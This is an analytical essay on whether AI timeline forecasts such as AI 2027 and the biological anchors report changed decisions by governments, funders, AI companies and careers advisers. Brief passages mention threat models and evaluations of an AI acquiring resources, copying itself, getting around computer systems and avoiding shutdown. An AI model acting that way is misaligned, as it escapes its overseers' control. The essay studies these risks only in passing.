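People who follow AI safety drew opposite conclusions from the exchange about a pause. Some considered it a remarkable success for one piece of writing. American officials have treated new technologies as a contest with China for years, and Vance had been among the firmest. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as NPR's Shivaram (2025) reported, and he warned other countries against working with America's adversaries. When he was asked about a pause three months later, he didn't dismiss it but asked whether China would pause too, which is what any sensible official would need to know. Mowshowitz took this as an opening bid, meaning that Vance might accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined. He wrote that this was a lot better than he would have expected.

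Others thought the scenario had failed. If it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had reached the right reader, but his first thought was that America might lose to China. Critics blamed the story. A Chinese theft drives the plot, and the rivalry takes up so much of the text that a reader who isn't already worried about AI safety could easily take it for a warning about China. An official who sees pausing and beating China as alternatives will choose to beat China.

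Douthat introduced both of the ideas that people later credited to the scenario or blamed on it. He brought up the pause and mentioned the arms race while asking about it. This weakens the assumption, shared by both sides, that the scenario had shaped Vance's answer. The comparison with Vance's Paris speech is also shaky, because a prepared speech to foreign governments is a poor guide to what he would have told a columnist that week, and nobody had publicly asked him about a pause before the interview.

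We can use the method from the previous section to show how little the interview proves. One claim is that reading *AI 2027* made Vance more open to a pause. The rival claim is that he read it and was no more open than before. His statement that he had read it doesn't favor either claim, since he read it in both cases. Suppose an investigator initially gives the first claim a 20% chance, because most documents don't change most politicians' minds. She then considers three things he said. The percentages are guesses.

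| What Vance said | Chance if the scenario made him more open | Chance if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| He didn't rule out a pause | 80% | 50% |
| He worried that China wouldn't pause | 70% | 90% |
| He expected a relatively slow pace of change | 30% | 60% |

Starting odds of 20% to 80% are 0.25, so the new odds are

0.25 × (0.8 / 0.5) × (0.7 / 0.9) × (0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 0.16,

which is a probability of about 13%. Someone more impressed by his answer on the pause might say that an unmoved Vance would have been that open only 30% of the time. The result is then 21%, almost exactly where the investigator started. The calculation also treats the three remarks as independent, which they probably aren't. Still, the interview barely changes the probability unless one makes much stronger assumptions than these.

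Both camps paid too little attention to Vance's remark about a slow pace of change. AI 2027 opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. If Vance had come to believe that, he probably would not have reassured truck drivers about their hours. The remark is only moderate evidence against a change of belief, because politicians like to reassure people about jobs.

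His other public statements suggest the same. In August 2025, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job*, he wrote that fear of mass unemployment from AI distracts people from the harm done by bad trade and immigration policies. The Blaze reported that he told Glenn Beck that America was perhaps one or two years ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, and that the AI he worried about was the kind that would help China build better weapons. In *AI 2027*, the greatest danger is an AI that neither government controls. None of these remarks reflects that idea or refers to an order, a budget or any other decision that the scenario could have altered.

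### The hearing in June

Few publicly named officials seem to have said that they read the scenario, and Vance is by far the clearest case. Finding an action that the scenario might have caused means looking at later events that dealt with similar worries.

The best candidate is a bill announced at a House hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the scenario came out. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. The committee deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the hearing's title ended with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), but several members were at least as worried about AI itself. Transformer's *Washington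 is waking up to AGI* reported that the lawmakers showed an awareness of the subject that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

*AI 2027* could have influenced Krishnamoorthi's decision to propose the bill. The scenario had been public since April and widely discussed on podcasts, so it may have reached his office before he settled on the bill. But it couldn't have prompted the bill if his staff had started drafting in March, before the scenario was published, and his announcement doesn't give a date for when they began.

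There are at least three rival explanations. By the time the scenario appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so an official could have got the idea from the companies. A year earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that also describes AIs automating AI research while America races China. Mowshowitz says Ivanka Trump read it. Finally, the members were hearing from witnesses whose job was to explain the subject.

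The remarks at the hearing fit these rivals at least as well as they fit the scenario. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and said that the testimony of one witness, Mr Beall, had made this clear. Krishnamoorthi introduced his fear of a rogue AI army with a clip from *The Matrix*, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The closest match to the scenario came from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who asked about the strategic surprise that could follow if AI automated research and development, but that automation is the central event of both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay.

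The bill's content doesn't show whether *AI 2027* influenced it either. In the invented example of the 72-hour rule, an odd provision revealed the source. *AI 2027* has no such provision to trace because it deliberately made no recommendations, and a requirement that AGI be aligned with human values could have come from almost anyone in the field. So the timing of the bill is only weak evidence of influence.

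Better evidence could exist. The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players each time, and lists congressional staffers among the participants. The claim would be very strong if, for example, one of Krishnamoorthi's aides had played in April and written him a memo about it in May. But the project mentions the staffers only as a group, so outsiders can't check whether any of them worked for him.

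### Where its influence is easier to trace

80,000 Hours' decision to make a film about *AI 2027* is the easiest decision to trace to the scenario, because the film retells it. The organization spent about $160,000 on the film, including some 450 hours of staff time. According to the review, the team needed hardly any time to choose the topic.

Even so, the counterfactual influence is smaller than it looks, because 80,000 Hours was starting a video programme that year anyway and would presumably have filmed something else. Its second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views by December, after three fewer months online. The choice of topic might therefore account for about six million views, though the review also credits the first film's emotional ending and wider sharing. The BBC World Service also had an unusually popular video on the scenario,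 which suggests that the story draws viewers. AI 2027 clearly changed what 80,000 Hours did, but the change was to publicise the forecast.

AI 2027 offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario to encourage debate, and some debate followed. A writer called Yitzi quickly produced a scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Steve Newman argued that the predicted speed-up needs every part of AI research to accelerate by a similar amount, so a single bottleneck would prevent it. Peter Johnson found that one of the timeline models barely depended on its starting point, so even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors conceded that they had built that part in a quick and dirty way but defended the trend behind it, and Lifland later said Johnson had led him to notice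 problems in the model.

In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave a mixed verdict on the scenario's reception. It had received more attention than he expected, perhaps at the 90th percentile of his predictions. Most of the response was positive, and he thought the people it had drawn into AI safety understood the threat more clearly than they would have otherwise. But he was disappointed by how little good work had built on it, especially given the attention, and found the alternative scenarios less exciting than the team had hoped. When the host asked how people had received the scenario, he didn't mention any decision by a government or a company. He might have known of one he couldn't discuss, but an author asked about his work's reception would usually mention a law it had changed, so his silence is weak evidence that it hadn't changed any.

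The authors kept revising their dates, and some readers took these revisions more seriously than anything else in the story. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch judged that parts of the forecast had begun to come true. The update also shows three of its forecasters moving towards later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved back towards earlier dates in the first months of 2026.

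The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published a set of scenarios that looks like the kind of response *AI 2027* had asked for. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures that range from a new AI winter, when progress stalls and investors lose interest, to an intelligence explosion. It is intended for policymakers who want to test a policy against all five. For example, if a new AI inspectorate would be useful in four of the futures and merely expensive in the fifth, a policymaker can support it without deciding which future is coming. *AI 2027* can't be used this way because both of its endings start from the same very fast progress.

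The evidence linking *AI 2027* to the European scenarios is weak. CFG says it wrote them because reports about AI's capabilities conflict, the possible effects are large and the people involved want different things. All of that was true before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and European officials have long used scenario planning. If CFG began work before that date, *AI 2027* can't have prompted the project, although it might still have influenced later drafts or made officials more willing to read the scenarios.

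Kokotajlo's team has moved closer to policy since publishing *AI 2027*. Within weeks of publication, the team wrote that it might start on recommendations and that the details needed a lot of work. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's blog published a proposal to test AI policies against concrete scenarios, and in December it published a post on early priorities for the American government. According to the AI Futures Project, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation followed in August 2026, after the release of a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and before Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Investigators can look for the specific proposals in these later documents in bills and executive orders, which they could not do with *AI 2027*.

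## Have AI timelines changed what funders, laboratories and careers advisers do?

A forecast's influence should be easier to find among foundations, AI companies and careers advisers than in governments. Many of the people who run these organisations know the forecasters personally, some make their own forecasts, and a few publish long explanations of their decisions, which politicians rarely do.

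### One chance in ten

The best record comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its head at the time, Karnofsky (2016), wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was only moderately confident in the 10%, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

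Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority that year. According to Karnofsky, AI risk would probably still have been one of its focus areas without the 20-year forecast, but a less important one. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the extra commitment was mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

This is much better evidence than a forecaster's claim to have influenced somebody, because the decision-maker wrote down at the time what he would have done with a different forecast. He also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved technical problems. His record is close to the decision log described earlier. But it is still his own account of his reasoning, and he had long thought that AI risk was important and neglected, which may have made him readier to accept a forecast that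 justified working on it.

The forecast also weakened an objection that Karnofsky had given a lot of weight, which was that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety research done in 2016 would be useless. This is much less convincing if transformative AI might be only 20 years away. But the timeline was only one of his two reasons for changing his mind. He had also come to believe that some technical work was worth doing whatever the date.

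Very little of Karnofsky's 10% estimate came from a long document. He thought that the experts in published surveys were mostly giving off-the-cuff answers, and he found trends in computing power of little help. He relied more on detailed discussions with three friends who worked in AI, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems researchers still had to solve. He acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample and that he was drawing on "a large number of undocumented conversations". He wrote the essay afterwards to explain his view to outsiders. So the clearest case of an AI timeline changing a decision also supports the LessWrong commenter's belief that conversations have more influence than documents.

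### What the biological anchors report added

Four years later, Ajeya Cotra wrote her report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, had taken about 10²³ calculations. Nobody knew how many calculations transformative AI would take, so Cotra used several guesses from biology. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain and how far ahead an AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The highest guess counted all the calculations that animal brains have performed over evolution. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them, then compared them with the expected growth in "effective" computation, which also counts gains from better algorithms.

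A simplified version shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective computation as GPT-3. If the amount available grows 3.6-fold a year, developers reach the target in

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years,

or about 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they need about 12 years and get there in 2032. These are the actual growth rates that Scott Alexander compares in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The first is roughly what Cotra expected and the second is what Epoch AI measured. Cotra had been about right on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year and which actually improved by about 200%. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

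The 169-page report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In his earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander said the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. That was a reasonable prediction, but public confirmation is hard to find. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a list of grants it made or refused because of the report.

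Cotra's report may also have had only a small effect because Karnofsky had been acting since 2016 as though there were at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Her estimate of a 10% chance by 2031 gave him no reason to change course. The report could have made Open Philanthropy more confident, or made its position easier to defend. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that he found the method very useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms of it.

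Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thinks the report did a lot of harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that a median timeline of about 30 years and a low estimate of the danger had controlled the funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would decide whether his own institute got grants. He asked people with inside knowledge to contradict him with proof that, before ChatGPT, anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the danger had been able to direct substantial sums.

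A researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020, but thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research. People who want to reduce the danger from AGI nearly always plan for it to arrive early, because they can do most about those cases. Suppose a grant does ten units of good if AGI arrives within 15 years, and one unit if it arrives later, when many other people will have had time to do the same work. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the early case accounts for 2 of the 2.8 expected units, and with a 40% chance it accounts for 4 of 4.6, so the funder should support the same kind of research either way.

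The researcher's argument applies much less well to grant proposals for campaigns to convince the public that AGI is close, and the researcher did not claim to know how Open Philanthropy treated those. Yudkowsky and the researcher were both relying on memory, so a list of rejected applications, with the reasons, would be better evidence than either account.

The same discussion contains some hints that views other than the official one mattered. The researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy about a belief, and the person refused to answer for fear that grantees would adopt the funder's opinions. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the organisation wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality in case they encouraged others to build AI. If unofficial views did matter, comparing grants only with published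 forecasts would miss part of what guided them.

### The tournament and the $25 million

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would influence its views on two questions, one of which was the chance of AGI by 2043 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). One of the first-prize essays argued that financial markets weren't expecting advanced AI within 30 years. When announcing the winners, Schukraft (2023) cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. The contest is good evidence that somebody at the funder read challenges to its forecasts. Similar evidence is lacking for most readers of AI forecasts.

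Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought subject experts and skilled forecasters together to estimate the chances of various catastrophes and try to persuade each other. They mostly failed to change each other's minds about AI. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the most concerned third of participants and 0.01% among the least concerned third.

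Both groups nevertheless expected nearly the same scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Both thought that by 2030 the best AI would score about 87% on a well-known mathematics test and about 89% on a general knowledge test. Good scores on these tests therefore couldn't show which group was right about the danger.

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for harder benchmarks that would test whether AI agents could do consequential real-world work, including tasks that would take a human expert several hours. It hoped the results would bring sceptics and worriers closer together. Open Philanthropy says it closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

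The Institute's chief executive has claimed that the tournament partly inspired this call, citing what somebody told the Institute and the call's own references to the tournament. Outsiders can't check what the Institute was told, but the call does cite the tournament. In one footnote, Open Philanthropy uses the similar benchmark forecasts to show that debate wasn't producing agreement. In another, it describes a follow-up study that asked the two camps a harder question, whether a testing group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the answer could change somebody's mind.

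Open Philanthropy did not say in the call that the tournament had prompted it. The main text lists the tournament, a forecasting study, as an example of the kind of project the call would not fund, because the money was for benchmarks. The reasons Open Philanthropy gave included the surprisingly fast progress of systems like GPT-4 and widespread complaints about existing tests. Cotra drafted most of the text and already oversaw grants for research to clarify the risks from AI, so she might well have launched something similar without the tournament.

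Still, this is a stronger case than most. The tournament's results were public by September 2023, before Open Philanthropy held a webinar about the call in November, so the timing is consistent with influence. The citations also concern the exact problem the call was meant to solve, which makes them stronger evidence than a passing mention. "Partly inspired" seems a fair description. An internal memo proposing the call because of the tournament would be close to conclusive.

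The tournament deserves credit for only part of the $25 million. If it made the call ten percentage points more likely, it moved $2.5 million in expectation, some of which would otherwise have gone to other useful projects. Open Philanthropy also used the call to fund forecasting, giving the forecasting platform Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments that compared AI forecasters with human ones. A smaller companion call had closed after $2 million in grants, one of which, according to Coefficient Giving, funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects.

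### Careers advice

The expected date of AGI matters more directly to careers advisers than to most funders. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2025 may finish it in 2031. That would give her 14 years to use what she learned if AGI is likely to arrive in 2045, but if it's likely to arrive in 2030, she should probably look for a job now instead of starting the doctorate.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that made the film about *AI 2027*, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work on the transition to AGI. One of its main reasons was that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five years earlier. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the shorter timeline changed how much of its effort went to AI but not the ranking.

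The scenario can't explain much of the change, because it came out two weeks after the announcement. Staff at 80,000 Hours might have seen a draft, but the obvious rival explanation is that they had watched five years of visible progress in AI. The announcement is therefore good evidence that a belief about timelines changed what an organisation did, but much weaker evidence that any particular forecast produced that belief.

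The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive believes that timelines have also had major effects on individual careers. That's plausible, since people in this field talk about timelines constantly. He gave examples of influential forecasts, but no count of people who had changed jobs because of them. 80,000 Hours could test whether timelines affect careers by asking users what they plan to do and when they expect AGI, both when they first apply for advice and a year later.

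### AI companies

AI companies' safety policies mostly depend on what a model can do, so companies can apply them without predicting when a model will be able to do it. In its call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy quotes an early example from Anthropic, which planned to test whether a model could acquire resources, get around computer systems and avoid being shut down. The tests would use tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours.

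A company that ties its safeguards to a capability threshold still needs a forecast to know when to start preparing. If better security takes 18 months to build, and the company expects its models to become dangerous in 12 months, it should have started six months ago. Forecasts can also help set the threshold, for example by estimating how much a safeguard would reduce the chance that terrorists use a model to make a biological weapon. The Institute's chief executive considers such conditional forecasts the most useful kind for decision-makers.

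The Institute's chief executive has claimed that its work informed decisions about leading companies' policies, mostly on biological and cyber risks, but that he couldn't publish the details. He named no company, clause or date. One commenter replied that the policies weren't very good, and that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the Institute. The commenter also worried that the advice might have made the policies worse, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought extinction from AI very unlikely. The chief executive answered that superforecasters and specialists had tended to agree on the biological and cyber questions that the companies asked about. Outsiders can't settle this argument unless a company publishes the forecast it used alongside the old and new versions of a policy.

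His other example was Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and has predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. The chief executive thinks this forecast informs a lot of Anthropic's work and its dealings with policymakers. That seems likely, but Amodei is also trying to build what he predicts, so it's hard to tell whether the forecast shaped the company's plans or the plans shaped the forecast. He was also one of the three friends who advised Karnofsky in 2016. A small group of people have been both advising on these decisions and making them for a decade, so they can influence each other more easily, but it's harder to trace that influence to any one document.

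### The April 2026 argument

The former top-ranked Manifold forecaster who wanted funders to stop supporting forecasting estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it, including money for research institutes, prediction platforms and software. He thought people had also put in thousands of years of work. The total is his own estimate, but some of the spending is public. Schukraft, for instance, reports two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute that together came to $6.3 million over three years.

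He compared forecasting to the blockchain, another tool whose fans keep looking for a problem it could solve. He argued that it made sense to try a few speculative grants, but that a funder that takes such risks has to stop funding the ones that don't work. He also thought the pattern of spending showed that forecasts weren't very useful. If they were, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools.

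His standard of proof was demanding. He pointed to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that had passed or nearly passed. Randomised trials of bed nets support the malaria claim. His claim about AI laws has the same problem as any claim about the effects of forecasts, since nobody knows which laws would have passed anyway. But he is right that forecasting has no success as well supported as the bed nets.

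The Institute's chief executive conceded in his reply that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He wrote that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that he would rather have found experts whom people could trust. He added that researchers still had trouble fitting forecasts to the choices decision-makers faced. He thought the numbers were most useful alongside detailed reports that explained the reasoning.

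He defended the work mainly by giving examples, which differ a lot in how far an outsider can check them.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Forecasts informed AI companies' safety policies | Nothing specific |
| The Institute's test of AI forecasters interested senior US national security officials | The test exists, but the officials are anonymous, and interest isn't a decision |
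| The tournament partly inspired the call for benchmarks | The citations, the order of events and the grants |
| Major publications, including the International AI Safety Report, cite the Institute | The citations, which are evidence of reach and perhaps of reading |
| The Institute did commissioned research to inform grants at Coefficient Giving | Little, unless the funder publishes what it learned |

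The Institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders and let them judge the value. This is better than asking everyone to take its word, but funders also want their past grants to look wise, so an independent reviewer would be more convincing.

The chief executive also argued that people should compare the Institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, because their benefits are also spread thinly over many readers. The comparison is fair, but it mainly shows that funders support a lot of research without knowing what it achieves, since he admitted to being disappointed by most attempts to evaluate think tanks. His better argument was that governments and philanthropists spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a small share of that on better forecasts could pay for itself even if the forecasts only rarely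 changed a decision.

Another commenter objected that people who defend forecasting tend to assume its influence is good. A forecast that changes a company's policy might improve the policy or weaken it, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence about which had happened. A forecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made several grants for forecasting, thought that the number itself might matter less than the work of producing it. The charity had recently funded a forecasting team at a think tank on international security. Nearly everyone consulted about that grant regarded accurate forecasts as something of a by-product, and valued the process for making people ask clear questions and air their disagreements. If most of the benefit comes from that process, a search for decisions that changed because of a published probability would miss it.

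Eva Vivalt, an economist who works unpaid on a platform for forecasting the results of social science research, proposed a rough estimate of the value of forecasts, based on how much money they inform and how much better it gets spent. She could think of interested organisations and governments that together spend over $100 billion a year, although she expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with forecasts. If forecasts inform 1% of $100 billion and improve that part by 1%, they are worth $10 million a year. If both figures are 0.1%, they are worth $100,000. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to rule out either answer, and the original poster distrusted any argument that multiplies a tiny percentage by an enormous sum.

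Vivalt also wrote that she knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, but that she was running one. She doesn't appear to have published results as of October 2026.

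## Do officials read long forecasts, and do meetings work better?

Karnofsky could form a view of AI timelines by talking to three friends who worked in the field. A minister mostly sees documents that several other people have shortened, and few of those people have time to read 70 pages. In experiments, officials often change their minds when somebody shows them a short, clear finding, on paper or in person. But nobody seems to have directly compared meetings with documents, and officials who accept a finding often don't act on it.

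### From the inbox to the minister

In 2026, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which runs forecasting workshops for government teams, described this process unusually bluntly. The director used to be a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury and led the team handling its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine.

The director outlines eight stages that a problem goes through in a central government. Someone identifies it. Researchers, campaigners and companies publicise it with long reports and round tables. Policy officials start to monitor it, then write to their seniors about it. The seniors tell them to ignore it, keep watching or come back with options. The officials write up the options with a recommendation, the minister chooses one, and the officials turn the choice into a draft law, a business case or a consultation. The director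 thinks most work on AI safety targets the first two stages, and claims to have had a lot of success by skipping them and handing officials finished advice or a draft law.

Suppose a 70-page forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. A junior official skims the summary and writes two sentences about it in a note on next year's budget for testing AI models, leaving out the arguments, the range of dates and the list of things that might prove the forecast wrong. Her manager cuts one of the sentences. Senior officials and the minister's private office must then clear the note, and according to the director, they would probably send back a raw percentage as too technical. So the junior official changes it to "AGI could arrive by the end of the decade", and the minister can't tell whether the forecasters meant 5% or 50%.

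Leaving the number in might not have helped. The director worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and thinks most ministers who received a probability wouldn't know what to do with it. The director believes numbers are useful earlier, among the officials who write the advice. People in policy meetings use words like "perhaps" and "likely" to avoid committing themselves, and a number can reveal that two colleagues who seemed to agree are 40 percentage points apart, so that they can find out why.

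The director would count a better-reasoned memo as a success even if the final advice looked the same. That's reasonable for someone who trains officials, since better habits may improve later decisions. But if the minister gets the same advice and does the same thing, the forecast didn't change that decision.

The director also says that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions nobody in government has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who had built AI forecasting tools told the director that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than probabilities. This criticism applies more to forecasting tournaments than to scenarios. A scenario can show an official a problem she hadn't thought of, but only if she reads it or hears about it.

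The director asked dozens of policy officials about the big forecasting platforms and research reports. Most laughed and said they had no time for them, and others had never heard of the platforms. This testimony is useful, but it isn't a survey, and the director has a stake in the matter. Funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research, while the director failed to get funding for workshops that the training team for Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted.

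Software may now do some of the summarising. Britain's technology department had a tool, Redbox, that helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings. The department has since shut it down, as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reported. But the Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* page describes that department's own successor to Redbox, called Assist, which can analyse documents. A tool like this could make it much easier for an official to find out what a 70-page forecast argues, but it would also give her another reason not to read the full forecast.

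### Forecasting platforms inside government

Officials can also make forecasts themselves instead of reading them, as they did on Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, once the largest forecasting tournament in Europe. During the covid-19 pandemic, officials worried that their focus on the virus was making them miss slower or more distant problems. One October, the platform's users answered questions about Mozambique, and their forecasts suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than people had thought. Others then looked more closely, and the forecast turned out to be right. This is a fairly good example of a forecast changing a priority, though there's no public sign that it changed what Britain did.

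The Swift Centre's director reports that Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market and that American intelligence has ended its own, but gives no reasons for either closure. The director doesn't name the British market, but it is presumably Cosmic Bazaar, which a commenter quoted earlier described as still running. Governments also close useful programmes, so the closures don't prove that the forecasts were useless. Still, if ministers had relied on the forecasts, somebody would probably have fought to keep the markets open.

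The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, tried to make its forecasts useful by asking departments what they wanted to know. Its examples were when an essential IT upgrade would work, how many people would sign up to a flagship scheme, and how many staff a stretched team would lose over the next six months. These questions are more mundane than when AGI will arrive, but somebody in the department has to act on the answers. An AI timeline could help answer questions of this kind. For example, a testing agency has to decide how many people to hire by 2028, which depends a lot on how capable it expects AI to be by then.

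### How many people open a policy report?

Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads and citations for 1,611 policy reports that the World Bank published in its financial years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them, nearly a third. Only about 13% had at least 250 downloads, and 25 reports had more than 1,000. Of the 1,201 reports listed on Google Scholar, 1,054 had no citations.

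People didn't necessarily ignore long or complicated reports. Reports that cost more to produce and those that covered several sectors tended to get more downloads. That may be because the Bank spends more on subjects that more people care about.

Download counts can miss the readers who matter most. As the development news site Devex pointed out, people can read a report without downloading it. The World Bank wrote many of these reports for a particular government, which might have received its copy by email. A post on the Bank's blog said in reply to the study that the clients who commissioned the reports do read them. It cited a survey in which respondents said, in more than three-quarters of their answers, that a report had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions.

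That survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Doemeland and Trevino note, it covered 210 projects, only 113 had an answer to that question, and the head of each project could choose who received the survey. If none of the other 97 projects changed anything, the share falls from 77% to about 41%. Even 41% would be very high for a long AI forecast. The main difference is probably the client, since a government that commissions a report has already decided that it wants an answer and has usually assigned someone to receive it.

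*AI 2027* had around a million visits in its first weeks, far more attention than the typical World Bank report or AI forecast gets. Downloads of the World Bank reports were extremely lopsided, with an average of 110 and a maximum of 2,955, and attention to AI forecasts is probably lopsided too. Someone deciding whether to spend a year on a new scenario shouldn't expect it to reach as many people as *AI 2027* did.

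### What a short text can do

The best evidence that writing alone can persuade people in politics comes from an experiment in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). Coppock, Ekins and Kirby randomly assigned people to read one real opinion piece or none, then asked for their views on several policies. They ran the experiment separately on members of the public, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and on an elite sample of congressional staffers, journalists and other professionals. The pieces argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

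Reading a piece raised the share of the elite sample who agreed with it by 12 percentage points on average, according to the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where two of the researchers worked. Cato also paid the participants, but it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, puts the average effect at 0.28 standard deviations for the 2,181 elite participants and 0.52 for the 3,571 members of the public. Of the four pieces the elites saw, all but the one about veterans had a clear effect.

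The World Economic Forum (2018) also reported that the gap between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first ten days, then hardly changed for the rest of the month. The month-long result comes from the public sample, because the researchers followed up with the elites only once, after ten days.

These participants had agreed to take part, unlike most officials who receive a forecast. The researchers emailed 32,500 professionals to recruit their elite sample, and only about one in fifteen completed the survey. The experiment therefore shows how reading the piece affects beliefs, but provides very little evidence about whether a busy staffer would have opened it. It also measured survey answers rather than votes or budgets.

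Nobody knows whether a short piece about AGI would do better or worse. Coppock and colleagues expected smaller effects among elites partly because elites have heard more of the arguments and hold steadier opinions. A staffer who has argued about taxes for ten years may have no opinion about AGI, so one good article on AGI could shift her views more than one on taxes would. A later article arguing that AGI is a century away could then shift them back.

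Brazilian officials responded to even less text. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would help in their own towns. The officials could then buy the result of a study of a similar programme with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards the study's, though about a quarter of them didn't move at all.

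These officials changed their minds without a presentation, so they didn't need a meeting. But the researchers had picked the topic, reduced each study to one number and waited while the officials read it. They also measured the officials' beliefs only minutes later.

### What officials do with uncertainty

The range of dates in a timeline forecast may be the part officials are worst at using. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who help run development programmes. Participants first assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects. They then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and assigned probabilities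 again.

Participants paid too little attention to the margins of error, and they changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Compared with someone who started from the same beliefs and followed Bayes' rule, they could end up expecting an effect almost 10% larger, with a range of uncertainty 31% narrower. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

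This is a serious problem for AI timelines because an official who ignores the spread will treat two forecasts with the same median as equivalent, even if only one shows a real chance of AGI arriving before she could staff a testing agency.

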